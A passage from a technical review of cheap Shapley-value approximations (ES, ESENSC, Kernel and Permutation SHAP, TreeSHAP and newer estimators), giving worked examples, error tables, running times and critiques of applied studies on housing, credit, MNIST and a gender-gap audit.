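The bound can fail when some features are inactive. For example, suppose four features have just two interactions, −12 for features 1 and 2, and 12 for all four. No interaction involves exactly three features, so the bound would be zero. But features 1 and 2 have neither a solo effect nor a leave-one-out effect, because hiding either one from the full input removes both interactions, which sum to zero. ESENSC gives zero to all four features, while the Shapley values are −3, −3, 3 and 3. Inactive features that really are null don't cause this problem, because leaving them out doesn't change what either rule gives the other features, so the bound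 holds for those that remain. The 2n + 2 values aren't enough to tell whether an inactive feature is null.

### Wrong signs, jumps and the loss of linearity

Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 again produce 12 jointly, but the fourth now adds 1 to the output instead of being null.

| | Features 1, 2 and 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Solo effect | 0 each | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 12 each | 1 |
| Midpoint | 6 each | 1 |
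| ES | 3 each | 4 |
| ESENSC | 4.5 each | −0.5 |
| Shapley value | 4 each | 1 |

The midpoints sum to 19 and the total is 13, so the correction subtracts 1.5 from each of the four active features. Feature 4 adds exactly 1 to every coalition it joins, so its midpoint is 1 and its ESENSC attribution is −0.5, even though no feature in this model ever lowers the output. ES is further from the Shapley values and ranks feature 4 first, but it gives feature 4 the correct sign. For someone who wants to know whether a feature raised or lowered an applicant's risk, ESENSC's error could well be more harmful than ES's, even though it is smaller.

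ESENSC's attributions also jump when a feature's effect reaches zero. If we shrink the effect of feature 4 from 1 to 0.001, its attribution falls to −1.499. At exactly zero, the feature becomes inactive, its attribution rises to 0, and the other three attributions drop from 4.5 to 4.

The null-player axiom therefore protects fewer irrelevant features than one might expect. If a tree ensemble never splits on a column, that column's effects are exactly zero, apart from rounding errors. A neural network trained on an irrelevant column will usually keep small weights for it, so the column has tiny effects and counts as active. If most columns are like that, ESENSC is in practice the uncorrected average. Because of rounding, an analyst will need to treat effects below some threshold as zero anyway, but this only moves the jump from zero to the threshold.

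The same example shows that ESENSC is not linear. It therefore falls outside the family of efficient, linear and symmetric rules that *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025) studies, which includes ES, ENSC and the Shapley value. If we split the model into the three-way interaction and the separate effect of feature 4, ESENSC gives 4, 4, 4, 0 for the first part and 0, 0, 0, 1 for the second. These add up to the correct Shapley values, 4, 4, 4 and 1, but explaining the whole model at once gives 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 and −0.5. For a random forest, averaging the attributions of the individual trees may give a different answer from explaining the forest, because a tree often ignores features that other trees use.

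### Features that wrongly get zero

A feature can be inactive without being null. In the fraud model, when all nine warning signs are present, hiding any one of them doesn't change the output, and no sign has an effect on its own. ESENSC therefore gives all the credit to the new account. The mistake is small here, since the Shapley value gives each sign only about 0.01.

It can be much larger. For example, suppose a model returns 1 if at least three of five conditions hold, none holds in the background data, and all five hold in the case being explained. Adding one condition to the background has no effect, and neither does removing one from the case. No feature is active, so ESENSC is undefined because it would have to divide the total of 1 among zero features. ES and the Shapley value both give each condition 1/5.

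Hiraki and colleagues regard this exclusion as harmless, because real data will almost never produce a game in which every effect is exactly zero. An analyst could also fall back on the plain average, which gives 1/5 here as well. But if the same model also adds 0.1 for a sixth feature, the rule is defined again and does worse:

| | Each of the five conditions | Sixth feature |
|---|---|---|
| ES | 0.17 | 0.27 |
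| ESENSC | 0 | 1.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The sixth feature is the only active one, so it is assigned the credit for the whole majority vote. Correcting ES alone makes the same mistake with an exclusive-or, but here the mistake involves coalitions of intermediate size, which ESENSC never evaluates.

How likely this is depends on the background data. If each of the six features is instead present in half of the background cases, independently of the others, revealing one condition raises the chance of a majority from 50% to about 69%. All five conditions are then active, and ESENSC gives each of them 0.099 and the sixth feature 0.055, close to the Shapley values of 0.1 and 0.05.

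## Accuracy and running time against exact and sampled Shapley values

Most analysts who reject the equal-surplus rule would estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, which can be small, rather than compute them exactly. The relevant comparison for ES and ESENSC is therefore with estimates that use a similar number of coalition values, roughly one or two per feature.

### How the common estimators work

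Permutation SHAP reveals the features in several random orders and averages the changes, whereas the exact Shapley value uses every possible order. Sarpong and Commey note that the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a regression. It assigns one number to each feature and tries to match every coalition value by adding the members' numbers to the baseline. The numbers must add up to v(N) − v(∅), and the squared error for a coalition of s features has the weight

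1 / [s × (n − s) × (number of coalitions of size s)].

A regression over all coalitions returns the exact Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP saves time by using only a sample of them. The regression gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has about 49,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten. Many estimators therefore sample very small and very large coalitions more often, which *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) calls the border trick.

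Taken to its limit, the border trick produces the equal-surplus rules. Suppose Kernel SHAP uses only the baseline, the full prediction and the coalitions with one or n − 1 features. For feature i, the coalition of i alone pulls the estimate toward the solo effect, and the coalition without i pulls it toward the leave-one-out effect. Both have the same weight, so the best fit is the midpoint, and all the estimates are then shifted by the same amount to match the required total. The result is the average of ES and ENSC, which is also ESENSC when every feature is active. Dropping the coalitions with n − 1 features from the regression gives ES.

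ESENSC is thus close to a Kernel SHAP estimate that stops early. With 20 features, the 40 coalitions it uses besides the empty and full ones account for about 30% of the total weight in the full regression. Kernel SHAP can use more coalitions if there is time, but ES and ESENSC cannot.

TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and tree ensembles. It computes Shapley values from the structure of the trees, without sampling. It has two versions, which use different coalition values. The interventional version fills in unknown features from a background table. The path-dependent version needs no table. As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) defines it, this version follows the case's own branch at a split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it averages the two branches, weighting each by the number of training cases that went that way.

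Suppose a tree splits first on district and then, in the good district, on size. Large houses there cost 230 and small ones 190. Half of all houses are large, but in the good district 90% are. If we know only that a house is in the good district, the interventional version weights large and small houses equally and gets 210. The path-dependent version uses the proportions in that branch and gets 0.9 × 230 + 0.1 × 190 = 226. If the tree had split on size first but made the same predictions, the path-dependent version would have averaged over size at the top and also given 210.

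So the path-dependent version can give different explanations for two equivalent trees. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) acknowledges this inconsistency but says this version is the most widely used in practice because it is fast.

### One feature order and its reverse

The fastest form of Permutation SHAP uses a single order and its reverse. For the house, revealing location, then size, then door colour changes the average prediction by 10, 17 and 0. In the reverse order, door colour adds 0, size adds 5 and location adds 22. Averaging the two orders gives 16 for location, 11 for size and 0 for door colour, which are the Shapley values.

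Estimating Shapley values from two feature orders takes 2n coalition values, where n is the number of features. Both orders share the baseline and the full prediction, and each passes through n − 1 coalitions in between, so the total is 2 + 2(n − 1) = 2n. With 30 features and 100 background rows, this requires 5,901 model runs, compared with 3,101 for the equal-surplus rule (ES) and 6,101 for ESENSC.

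Harsanyi dividends show when the result is exact. An interaction appears only when its last member arrives, so the forward order gives the whole dividend to the last member, and the reverse order gives it to the member that was first in the forward order. Averaging the two orders gives each of these features half the dividend and any members between them nothing. The Shapley value also splits a pair's dividend equally, so a single order and its reverse are exact for any model whose interactions involve at most two features. A null feature belongs to no interaction and always gets zero.

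*Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves the exactness result, which the SHAP software manual had stated without proof. It also shows that Kernel SHAP has the same property if it evaluates every sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all other features.

The method handles larger interactions poorly. An example is the earlier model, in which features 1, 2 and 3 jointly produce 12 and feature 4 adds 1. The table uses the order 1-2-3-4.

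| Method | Coalition values | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| One order and its reverse | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| ESENSC | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley value | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Feature 2 gets nothing because it comes between features 1 and 3. If feature 1 came between features 2 and 3, it would get nothing instead. ES and ESENSC treat these three features alike, as they should, but give feature 4 the wrong amount. Using three orders, each with a different one of the three features in the middle, would correct the error, but with four features this already requires all 16 coalition values.

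The errors are confined to the features that interact. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if a model is a sum of parts with no features in common, even a single order gives each part the right total. In the table, features 1 to 3 together get exactly 12, whereas ES gives them 9 and ESENSC gives them 13.5.

Their numerical example shows the same pattern. In a model with five features, the first two interact only with each other, and the other three interact in a more complicated way. Averaging over one feature order and its reverse gives the first two features exactly their Shapley values, −0.8153 and −0.1830. The attribution for feature 4 is 0.88 too high, and those for features 3 and 5 are each 0.44 too low, as one would expect from a three-way interaction with feature 4 in the middle of the order. Kernel SHAP with 100 random coalitions and their complements gives −0.8593 for the first feature,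 so it doesn't keep the two groups of features separate.

To compare the methods more generally, we add up the squared errors that a single interaction causes. For an interaction of t features with a dividend of 1, using one order and its reverse gives a total of 1/2 − 1/t, whatever the order. The total is 1/t − 1/n for ES and (t − 2)²/4 times that for ESENSC, if every feature is active. The table gives the results for 20 features. The last column is an expected value over random orders.

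| Size of the interaction | ES | ESENSC | One order and its reverse | Ten orders and their reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Coalition values needed | 22 | 42 | 40 | at most 382 |

With about 40 coalition values, ESENSC is more accurate for interactions of three or four features, and the single order is more accurate for larger ones. ES has a low squared error for the ten-way interaction because squaring gives little weight to its many small errors, but it still gives half of the dividend to the ten features outside the interaction.

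The dependence on order causes practical problems. With random orders, explaining the same loan application twice could give two different answers. With one fixed order, the answers are repeatable, but a feature in the middle of the order tends to lose credit to features near the ends. But disagreement between orders helps in estimating error. Mayer and Wüthrich derive standard errors for the sampled estimates, which were accurate in their small examples. Neither ES nor ESENSC comes with an error estimate.

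### Another rule with the same coalition values

Hiraki and colleagues also test an adjusted version of the Gately value, a rule from the 1970s for sharing the gains from regional cooperation. The adjusted version uses the same 2n + 2 coalition values as ESENSC but does not add an equal share to each attribution. Each feature gets α times its solo effect plus (1 − α) times its leave-one-out effect, with α chosen so that the attributions add up to the right total.

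For the house, the solo effects sum to 15, the leave-one-out effects sum to 39 and the total is 27, so α is 1/2 and the attributions are 16, 11 and 0. For the three-way interaction plus a feature worth 1, the sums are 1 and 37 and the total is 13, so α is 2/3. The attributions are 4, 4, 4 and 1, which are exactly the Shapley values, whereas ES and ESENSC both give wrong values.

The method is exact for models in which every interaction involves the same number of features, t, unless the residual is zero. This follows from the collinearity result of Dragan and colleagues. For these models, the Shapley value weights the leave-one-out effects by 1/t, and the requirement that the attributions add up determines that weight even if t is unknown.

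Mixing interactions of different sizes can make α unstable. For example, if a pair has a dividend of 12 and a trio has one of −8, the solo effects and leave-one-out effects have the same sum, so α is undefined. When α falls outside the range from 0 to 1, Hiraki and colleagues switch to a proportional rule, which can again reverse rankings.

### Why evaluating complements helps

Paired sampling, which evaluates each coalition together with its complement, greatly improves most Shapley estimators. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why by proving that the Shapley value depends only on the differences v(S) − v(N without S). Adding the same amount to the values of a coalition and its complement therefore doesn't change the Shapley value.

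In the house example, location alone and the pair of size and door colour are complementary coalitions. If both coalition values were 6 higher, at 216 and 211, the Shapley values would still be 16, 11 and 0. ES would change from 14, 9 and 4 to 18, 7 and 2, because it uses the value for location alone but not the value for the pair. ENSC would change by the same amounts in the opposite direction, from 18, 13 and −4 to 14, 15 and −2, so the average of ES and ENSC would stay at 16, 11 and 0.

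A more general reason to combine the two rules is that a feature's midpoint depends on v(i) and v(N without i) only through their difference, so it excludes information that is irrelevant to the Shapley value. Attributions from ES alone include that information, and using more background rows doesn't remove it.

With paired sampling, Kernel SHAP also doesn't need to model pairwise interactions. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that, with paired samples, Kernel SHAP gives the same estimates as a regression with a separate term for every pair of features. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2026) instead fits interaction terms explicitly. With 20 features, its model has 210 parameters if it includes pairs and 1,350 if it also includes triples. If no interaction involves more than two features, 40 well-chosen coalition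 values are enough to find the Shapley values, though far too few to find the 210 parameters.

### The current standard

With a larger budget, newer estimators are much more accurate than Permutation SHAP. The benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues covers eight prediction tasks with 14 to 101 features. It tests 11 estimation methods on 30 randomly chosen predictions per task, using about 100 coalition values per feature in the main comparison. The table shows mean squared errors for six of the tasks, as a percentage of permutation sampling's error.

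| Task | Features | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (neural network) | 14 | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Real estate | 15 | 6% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Images (neural network) | 16 | 29% | 8% | 11% |
| Cancer | 30 | 29% | 273% | 4% |
| Health survey | 79 | 18% | 7% | 2% |
| Crime | 101 | 28% | 21% | 5% |

LeverageSHAP is a version of Kernel SHAP with a better way of choosing coalitions. RegressionMSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), trains a tree ensemble to predict coalition values, computes the ensemble's Shapley values and corrects them for its prediction errors. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP uses a tree ensemble to find the most important interactions, then includes them in a regression on paired samples. It had the best average rank, 1.5, against 5.6 for permutation sampling.

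Adaptive estimators use the coalition values found so far to decide which coalition to evaluate next. A few researchers had tried this before *ShaplEIG* (2026), which showed that it can give much more accurate estimates from the same number of coalition values. But choosing each coalition took so much computation that the method was practical only for slow models. Rundel and colleagues cut that overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. At equal total running time, their estimator is on average more accurate than the best non-adaptive ones when each coalition value takes at least a tenth of a second to compute and there is time to compute several thousand.

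These results don't show which method to use with only one or two coalition values per feature. With fewer than ten per feature, OddSHAP skips its regression and returns the tree ensemble's own Shapley values, which are about as accurate as the estimates from RegressionMSR or LeverageSHAP. The 11 methods also don't include ES or ESENSC. More computation can therefore give better estimates, but we don't know how the equal-surplus rules would rank against methods limited to the same number of coalition values.

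The benchmark suggests that ESENSC may suit tree ensembles better than deep networks. One of the 11 methods follows a fixed plan for choosing coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. On the cancer task, which uses a tree ensemble, this method's error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's. On the film reviews, which use a neural network, its error was more than twice that of permutation sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that large interactions are mostly negligible in tree models but not in deep networks. Pelegrina and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence that higher-order interactions barely exist in explanations of single predictions. If deep networks are an exception, ESENSC is riskier for them, because its error from a single interaction grows with the interaction's size.

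### Experiments on house prices and credit

Hiraki and colleagues compare the equal-surplus rules directly with exact Shapley values. The March 2026 version of their paper uses California Housing, a 1990 census dataset for predicting a district's median house value from eight features, including income, house age and location. To extend the comparison to 10, 12, 14 and 16 features, they add columns of random numbers and train a new model each time. They run the comparison on a neural network with two hidden layers and on an XGBoost tree ensemble.

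Their distance measure averages the absolute differences from the exact Shapley values over all features and predictions, then divides by the standard deviation of the model's predictions:

distance = [average of |attribution − Shapley value|] / [standard deviation of predictions].

A distance of 0.1 means that attributions are wrong on average by a tenth of the standard deviation of the predictions. In the house example, the errors of ES are 2, 2 and 4, which average 2.67. If the predictions had a standard deviation of 20, the distance would be 2.67/20, or about 0.13.

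For the neural network, ES and ENSC had what the researchers call relatively large deviations. The corrected average, ESENSC, was about as accurate as Permutation SHAP. The adjusted Gately value also came very close to the exact values. Kernel SHAP was so far off that the chart needed a scale up to 1.6, while 0.5 was enough for all the other methods.

For XGBoost, ESENSC was again as accurate as Permutation SHAP, clearly more accurate than Kernel SHAP, and also more accurate than TreeSHAP. The adjusted Gately value was somewhat less accurate than before. The results appear in charts rather than tables, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

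The November 2026 version concentrates on ESENSC and adds a random forest and a second dataset, HELOC, which contains applications for home-equity credit. The HELOC comparison uses 6 to 16 features. The experiments take the first 1,000 rows and set aside 200 of them (20%) for testing. This choice of rows may matter for California Housing, because the file lists districts by area, starting around Oakland. The first 1,000 rows therefore vary much less in location than the state as a whole, and a model trained on them has less chance to learn interactions between location and the other features.

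This version also reports rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. In the example with a three-way interaction and a fourth feature worth 1, ES ranks feature 4 above the other three and the Shapley value ranks it below them, so their rank correlation is −1. ESENSC's rank correlation with the Shapley value is 1, even though ESENSC gives feature 4 a negative attribution.

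Rank correlation and distance detect different mistakes. The rule adds the same share of the residual to every feature, which doesn't change their ranking by signed value, so rank correlation on that ranking tests only the solo effects. Rank correlation also treats all positions in the ranking alike. With many random columns, much of the score may depend on how a method orders attributions that are all close to zero.

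### What the experiments can establish

The random columns make the California Housing test easier than it looks. Going from 8 to 16 features adds no interactions except any that the model learns by mistake. The test shows whether a method can handle irrelevant inputs, but not 16 features that all matter. The HELOC data have more than 16 features of their own, so they allow a more realistic test.

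The distance measure in the March version also tends to fall as irrelevant features are added, as Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge. This can be misleading for ES. If the house example has six null features instead of one, the absolute errors add up to 18 across 8 features, so the measure, which is their average, is 2.25. With 14 null features, the total error rises to 21, but the average across 16 features falls by 42% to 1.31.

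Kernel SHAP's poor result probably reflects the set-up more than the method. With eight features, there are only 254 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, and a regression on all of them returns the exact Shapley values. Even the 16 coalitions of one or seven features would be enough to reproduce the plain average of ES and ENSC, and the corrected form of that average was accurate in the same experiments. The large error therefore probably comes from a very small or badly chosen sample, or from background data that differed from those in the exact calculation. Hiraki and colleagues say the number of sampled coalitions may be responsible but don't investigate further.

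TreeSHAP's values differ from the exact ones because the comparison used its default path-dependent version, which fills in unknown features differently and so computes a different quantity from the interventional Shapley values. The interventional version would have matched the exact values, apart from rounding, if it had used the same background data. The difference is therefore not an approximation error, and the comparison does not show that ESENSC is a better way to explain a tree ensemble.

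The interventional version could also have extended the XGBoost comparison well beyond 16 features, since Fumagalli and colleagues used it to compute exact Shapley values for models with up to 101. Enumerating all coalitions limits the comparison only for models without such a shortcut, such as neural networks.

Permutation SHAP is the fairest comparison for ESENSC here, but the experiments fixed its budget at 10(2n + 1) evaluations, which is 170 for 8 features and 330 for 16. ESENSC uses 18 and 34. Matching permutation SHAP with about a tenth as many coalition values is a good result, but a more informative test would run permutation SHAP on a single feature order and its reverse, which needs slightly fewer evaluations than ESENSC. If most interactions in these models involve only two features, both methods would be nearly exact, and there would be little reason to prefer ESENSC.

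ES and ENSC both have large errors, which cancel when the two are averaged. Pairwise interactions would produce this pattern, so they may be the cause.

The evidence on ES itself is unfavourable. It was noticeably less accurate than ESENSC in the only experiments here that show it separately, which used a dataset where half or more of the features are real. ESENSC's success isn't evidence for ES, because it depends on the leave-one-out effects, which ES doesn't use. The experiments also don't test the simple repair of withholding the residual from features with no solo effect.

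### Measured running times

Hiraki and colleagues measured running times for up to 512 features. The time to compute exact Shapley values grew exponentially and became impractical beyond 16 features. The time for the equal-surplus rules grew roughly in proportion to the number of features, with negligible differences between ES, ENSC and their average, ESENSC. ES was therefore barely faster than ESENSC in practice, even though it needs about half as many coalition values, at least when explaining predictions from scratch.

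Permutation SHAP took much longer than ESENSC, and Kernel SHAP was in between for the neural network. For XGBoost, TreeSHAP was faster than the sampling methods but slower than the equal-surplus rules. The gap between ESENSC and Permutation SHAP mostly reflects the chosen evaluation budget. At 512 features, ten orders and their reverses use 10,250 evaluations, while ESENSC uses 1,026. A single order and its reverse would use 1,024, so ESENSC's speed advantage would disappear.

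Hiraki and colleagues consider it a practical advantage that ES and ESENSC have no settings to tune, since a user of Permutation SHAP must decide how many orders to sample. But that user can also get more accurate results by sampling more orders, which takes longer. With ES or ESENSC, extra time can only improve the individual coalition values, for example by using more background rows.

The differences in running time matter most when each coalition value is slow to compute. If a model has 30 features and each coalition value takes a tenth of a second, ES would take 3.2 seconds per explanation, a single order and its reverse 6 seconds, and ESENSC 6.2 seconds. Permutation SHAP with the budget from these experiments would take about a minute, and an adaptive estimator with 3,000 coalition values would take at least five minutes. A more accurate explanation is worth a five-minute wait for one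 important decision. For 10,000 routine predictions, however, the adaptive estimator would take more than a month on a single machine, compared with about 17 hours for ESENSC and 9 hours for ES, or less if the analyst stores and reuses the one-feature averages.

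## Applications, and whether Shapley values are the right yardstick

The accuracy experiments measure how closely ES matches Shapley values. This is a good test only if Shapley values are good explanations, and some researchers consider them misleading. Three studies also use ES for purposes other than imitating SHAP, applying it to images and text, to loan decisions and in a fairness audit.

### Images, text and the FESP rule

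*Fair and Efficient Alternatives to Shapley-based Attribution Methods* introduced a rule called FESP (Fair-Efficient-Symmetric-Perturbation) in 2022 and tested it alongside ES on image and text classifiers. It reported that both rules produced better attribution maps than the leading methods of the time. An attribution map colours each pixel or word by its attribution.

FESP combines the value of a feature alone with the value of all the other features together. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the formula as

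FESP_i = w × v(i) − (1 − w) × v(N without i),

where w is a weight, and puts the cost at 2n + 1 coalition values. It also lists efficiency among the rule's properties, but a fixed weight doesn't guarantee that. Take the house example with the baseline subtracted from every coalition value. With w = 1/2, the formula gives location 2.5, size −2.5 and door colour −13.5, which sum to −13.5 instead of 27. There are two obvious ways to reach the right total:

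- Add the same amount to every feature. Here that is 13.5, and the attributions become 16, 11 and 0. In general, this turns the formula into a mixture of ES, with weight w, and ENSC, with weight 1 − w.
- Choose a different w for each prediction. For the house, w has to be about 1.21, which gives 13.2, 8.2 and 5.7. Door colour then gets even more credit than under ES.

The first version with w = 1/2 is the plain average of ES and ENSC, the starting point for ESENSC.

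How far a good attribution map supports ES depends on how the map is scored. A common kind of test changes the pixels in order of their attributions and records how quickly the prediction changes. ES adds the same share to every pixel, so this order is the order of the solo effects. The map also looks the same with or without the share if its colours run from the lowest attribution to the highest. A good score on such a test would therefore support the solo effects but provide no evidence for the equal share.

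Text looks like a difficult case for ES, because words often change each other's meaning. Suppose a classifier gives a ten-word review a 10% chance of being positive. The chance is 50% with every word hidden, 90% with only "good" visible, and 40% with only "not" visible. The other eight words have no effect. The Shapley value gives "good" 0.05 and "not" −0.45. ES gives them 0.33 and −0.17, and gives each of the other words −0.07. So "good" gets a large positive attribution in a review that the classifier rates as negative. Perhaps such phrases had little influence on the 2022 results, or the competing methods had problems of their own.

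By November 2026, *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* had described ES and FESP as common baselines that need little computation. It lists the centre of the imputation set (CIS) and ES as separate methods, although these are usually two names for one rule, so it is worth checking the formulas when comparing published results. Stéphane Mussard is an author on the loan study, the fairness audit and the 2022 paper.

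### Explaining what would get a loan approved

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that gets a different outcome, such as a rejected loan application changed enough to be accepted. Belahcen and Mussard ask how much each change contributes to the improvement. Only the changed features are players. A coalition's value is the model's output when the features in the coalition take their new values and the rest keep their old ones. This method uses no background table, so each coalition value takes a single model run.

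Their main example comes from the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants with 27 attributes. They train three classifiers and use the lowest of the three predicted probabilities of being creditworthy as the applicant's score. One applicant scores 0.144. Three search methods each find a set of changes that raises the score to at least 0.8, and three rules then divide the gain.

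The three rules are ES, the Shapley value, and Belahcen and Mussard's own micro-game Shapley value. The micro-game Shapley value divides each feature's change into small steps, five in this experiment, and treats each step as a player. For each interaction, it averages each step's contribution over the orders in which the steps could happen, then adds up the credit for each feature's steps. A feature gets more credit for an interaction if its own steps produce more of the increase.

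The table covers one of the three sets of changes, which raises the score by 0.657. The solo effects and the ESENSC column follow from the interactions that Belahcen and Mussard publish.

| Changed feature | Solo effect | ES | ESENSC | Shapley | Micro-game Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.251 | 0.301 | 0.339 | 0.333 | 0.439 |
| Loans elsewhere | 0.107 | 0.158 | 0.122 | 0.130 | 0.113 |
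| Credit history | 0.081 | 0.131 | 0.179 | 0.177 | 0.093 |
| Housing | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.012 |

The residual is 0.203, so ES adds 0.051 to every solo effect. Housing's ES attribution is almost four times its Shapley value, and three quarters of that attribution comes from the added share. Only the ES column might lead an applicant to think that changing housing was worth some effort, because housing's attribution is below 0.02 in all the others. ESENSC is much closer to the Shapley values. Its largest error is 0.007, compared with 0.050 for ES.

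ES and the micro-game value both rank loans elsewhere above credit history, but for different reasons. The Shapley value ranks credit history higher. Credit history has a strong interaction with the checking account, worth 0.132. ES does not depend on which features take part in this interaction. The micro-game value does, but it splits the interaction unevenly, with 0.114 going to the checking account and only 0.018 to credit history.

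It isn't clear that this uneven split is better than an equal one. Both features appear to be yes/no indicators, coded 0 or 1. If the model were evaluated only at those values and the points between them on the path were filled in by averaging, the interaction would grow symmetrically and the split would be equal. The uneven split therefore seems to depend on the model's output for values such as 0.4, which no applicant has.

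If ES divided each interaction separately, it would give the same result as the Shapley value. An interaction produces nothing until all its features have started to move, so a single step alone is worth zero. ES then gives every step the same amount, and because each feature has five steps, the features share the interaction equally, as they do under the Shapley value. Belahcen and Mussard therefore use ES only to compare the features' totals.

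Another set of changes, to the applicant's checking account, foreign-worker status and credit history, shows that ES can change which feature ranks first. ES ranks foreign-worker status first, with 0.291 against 0.287 for the checking account. The Shapley value ranks the checking account first, with 0.300 against 0.264 for foreign-worker status, and the micro-game value does so by a wider margin.

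Belahcen and Mussard then average the attributions over 144 applicants with low scores, using one of the classifiers. The three rules give similar results. For the loan amount, the average is 0.230 under ES, 0.237 under the Shapley value and 0.226 under the micro-game value. They interpret this similarity as a sign of robustness, but the counterfactuals change only 2.5 features on average, and ES always equals the Shapley value when one or two features change. The rules differ mainly on the minor features. For the number of existing credits, the average is 0.0021 under ES and 0.0001 under the Shapley value.

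With so few features, ES also saves little computation over the exact Shapley value. For four changed features, ES takes 6 model runs and the exact Shapley value takes 16. ES saves much more over the micro-game value, which needs up to 6^4 = 1,296 runs, one for each combination of steps.

### Turning a 1 into a 7

The same study includes a larger problem that uses images from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Belahcen and Mussard train a neural network that classifies 99.7% of the test images correctly. They then take an image of a 1 and an image of a 7 and treat the 109 pixels that differ noticeably between them as the features.

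The test of each rule starts with the image of the 1 and changes its pixels to their values in the 7, in the order the rule ranks them, highest first. A good ranking should make the network recognize a 7 after few changes. The micro-game value needed the fewest, ahead of both the ordinary Shapley value and ES.

This test doesn't use Shapley values as the standard, so an unfair yardstick can't explain ES's weaker result. The test also suggests that ES goes wrong after the first pixel, when the next pixel should work well with those already changed. If the attributions explain the probability of a 7, the first pixel can't be the cause, because the pixel ES ranks first has the largest solo effect and is therefore the best one to change alone.

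In averages over 200 pairs of images, both Shapley methods concentrated most of the credit on a small set of pixels, especially in the top bar of the 7, while ES spread it more thinly across the digit. This is expected from a rule that adds the same amount to every pixel, though a diffuse map is not necessarily wrong.

ES needs 111 model runs for 109 pixels. A sampled Shapley estimate needs 110 runs for each random order of the pixels, so an estimate from k orders takes about k times as many runs as ES. With ten steps per pixel, the micro-game value takes 1,091 runs per order. The better ranking therefore requires much more computation.

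### Explaining a gap between men and women

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use ES to study unfairness in a whole model rather than in individual predictions. Their dataset, Census Income, covers 48,842 people, about a quarter of whom earn more than $50,000 a year. A combination of five classifiers predicts who earns above that amount from age, years of education, weekly working hours and marital status.

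The measure of fairness is the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies. The published figures imply a rate of about 84% for men and 60% for women. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues divide these rates by 50%, the rate for random guessing, so the gap between men and women becomes 0.482.

They first treat the two groups as the players, and then divide each group's share among the four features. With only two players, ES and the Shapley value must agree, so both give 1.047 to men and 0.565 to women. The difference between these shares is simply the gap itself. The choice of rule matters only in the second step:

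| | ES: men | ES: women | ES: difference | Shapley: men | Shapley: women | Shapley: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.681 | −0.137 | 0.817 | 0.424 | −0.006 | 0.430 |
| Education | 0.009 | 0.161 | −0.152 | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Working hours | 0.126 | −0.092 | 0.218 | 0.257 | −0.023 | 0.281 |
| Marital status | 0.231 | 0.633 | −0.402 | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 |

The two rules rank the features in the same order, from those that widen the gap most to those that narrow it, but the amounts are very different. Age accounts for 170% of the gap under ES and 89% under the Shapley value. Education narrows the gap under ES but widens it under the Shapley value.

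Education gets a negative attribution under ES and a positive one under the Shapley value. Neither result is statistically significant in the main test, which uses a formula for the variance. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also run a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the test data. Its 95% intervals both exclude zero, running from −0.218 to −0.086 under ES and from 0.012 to 0.125 under the Shapley value. By the bootstrap, the disagreement comes from the rules and would not disappear with more data.

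The formula's intervals are also 1.4 to 1.9 times as wide for ES as for the Shapley value. ES depends heavily on a few coalition values, so errors in them are less likely to average out.

In the study's vote among five rules, a feature counts as unfair if it shows a significant difference under at least three of them. The votes are not independent, because the consensus value is the average of two of the other rules, ES and the Shapley value, and the least squares prenucleolus gives results very close to the Shapley value here. Age and working hours do pass under all five rules, which is reassuring. Marital status passes under four.

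Amri-Jouidel and colleagues suggest that removing marital status would increase the gap, because its contribution is negative. That doesn't follow from the attributions. Testing it would require comparing the model's performance with all four features to its performance with only the other three. ES doesn't use the three-feature value. The Shapley value does, but averages it with many others.

They also use a standard method to correct the model's unfairness, which reduces the gap from 0.482 to 0.047. The two rules give different attributions for the original gap, but after the correction no feature makes a significant difference under either rule.

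ES was no faster than the Shapley value with four features, although it needs only 6 coalition values instead of 16. On a 56-core computer, the bootstrap took 1 hour 37 minutes with ES and 1 hour 34 minutes with the Shapley value, so either the code computed values that ES doesn't need or most of the time went on other work. The variance formula handled all five rules in about 8 minutes. The large time saving in this study therefore comes from using the formula instead of the bootstrap, and would be available without ES.

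### When exact Shapley values mislead

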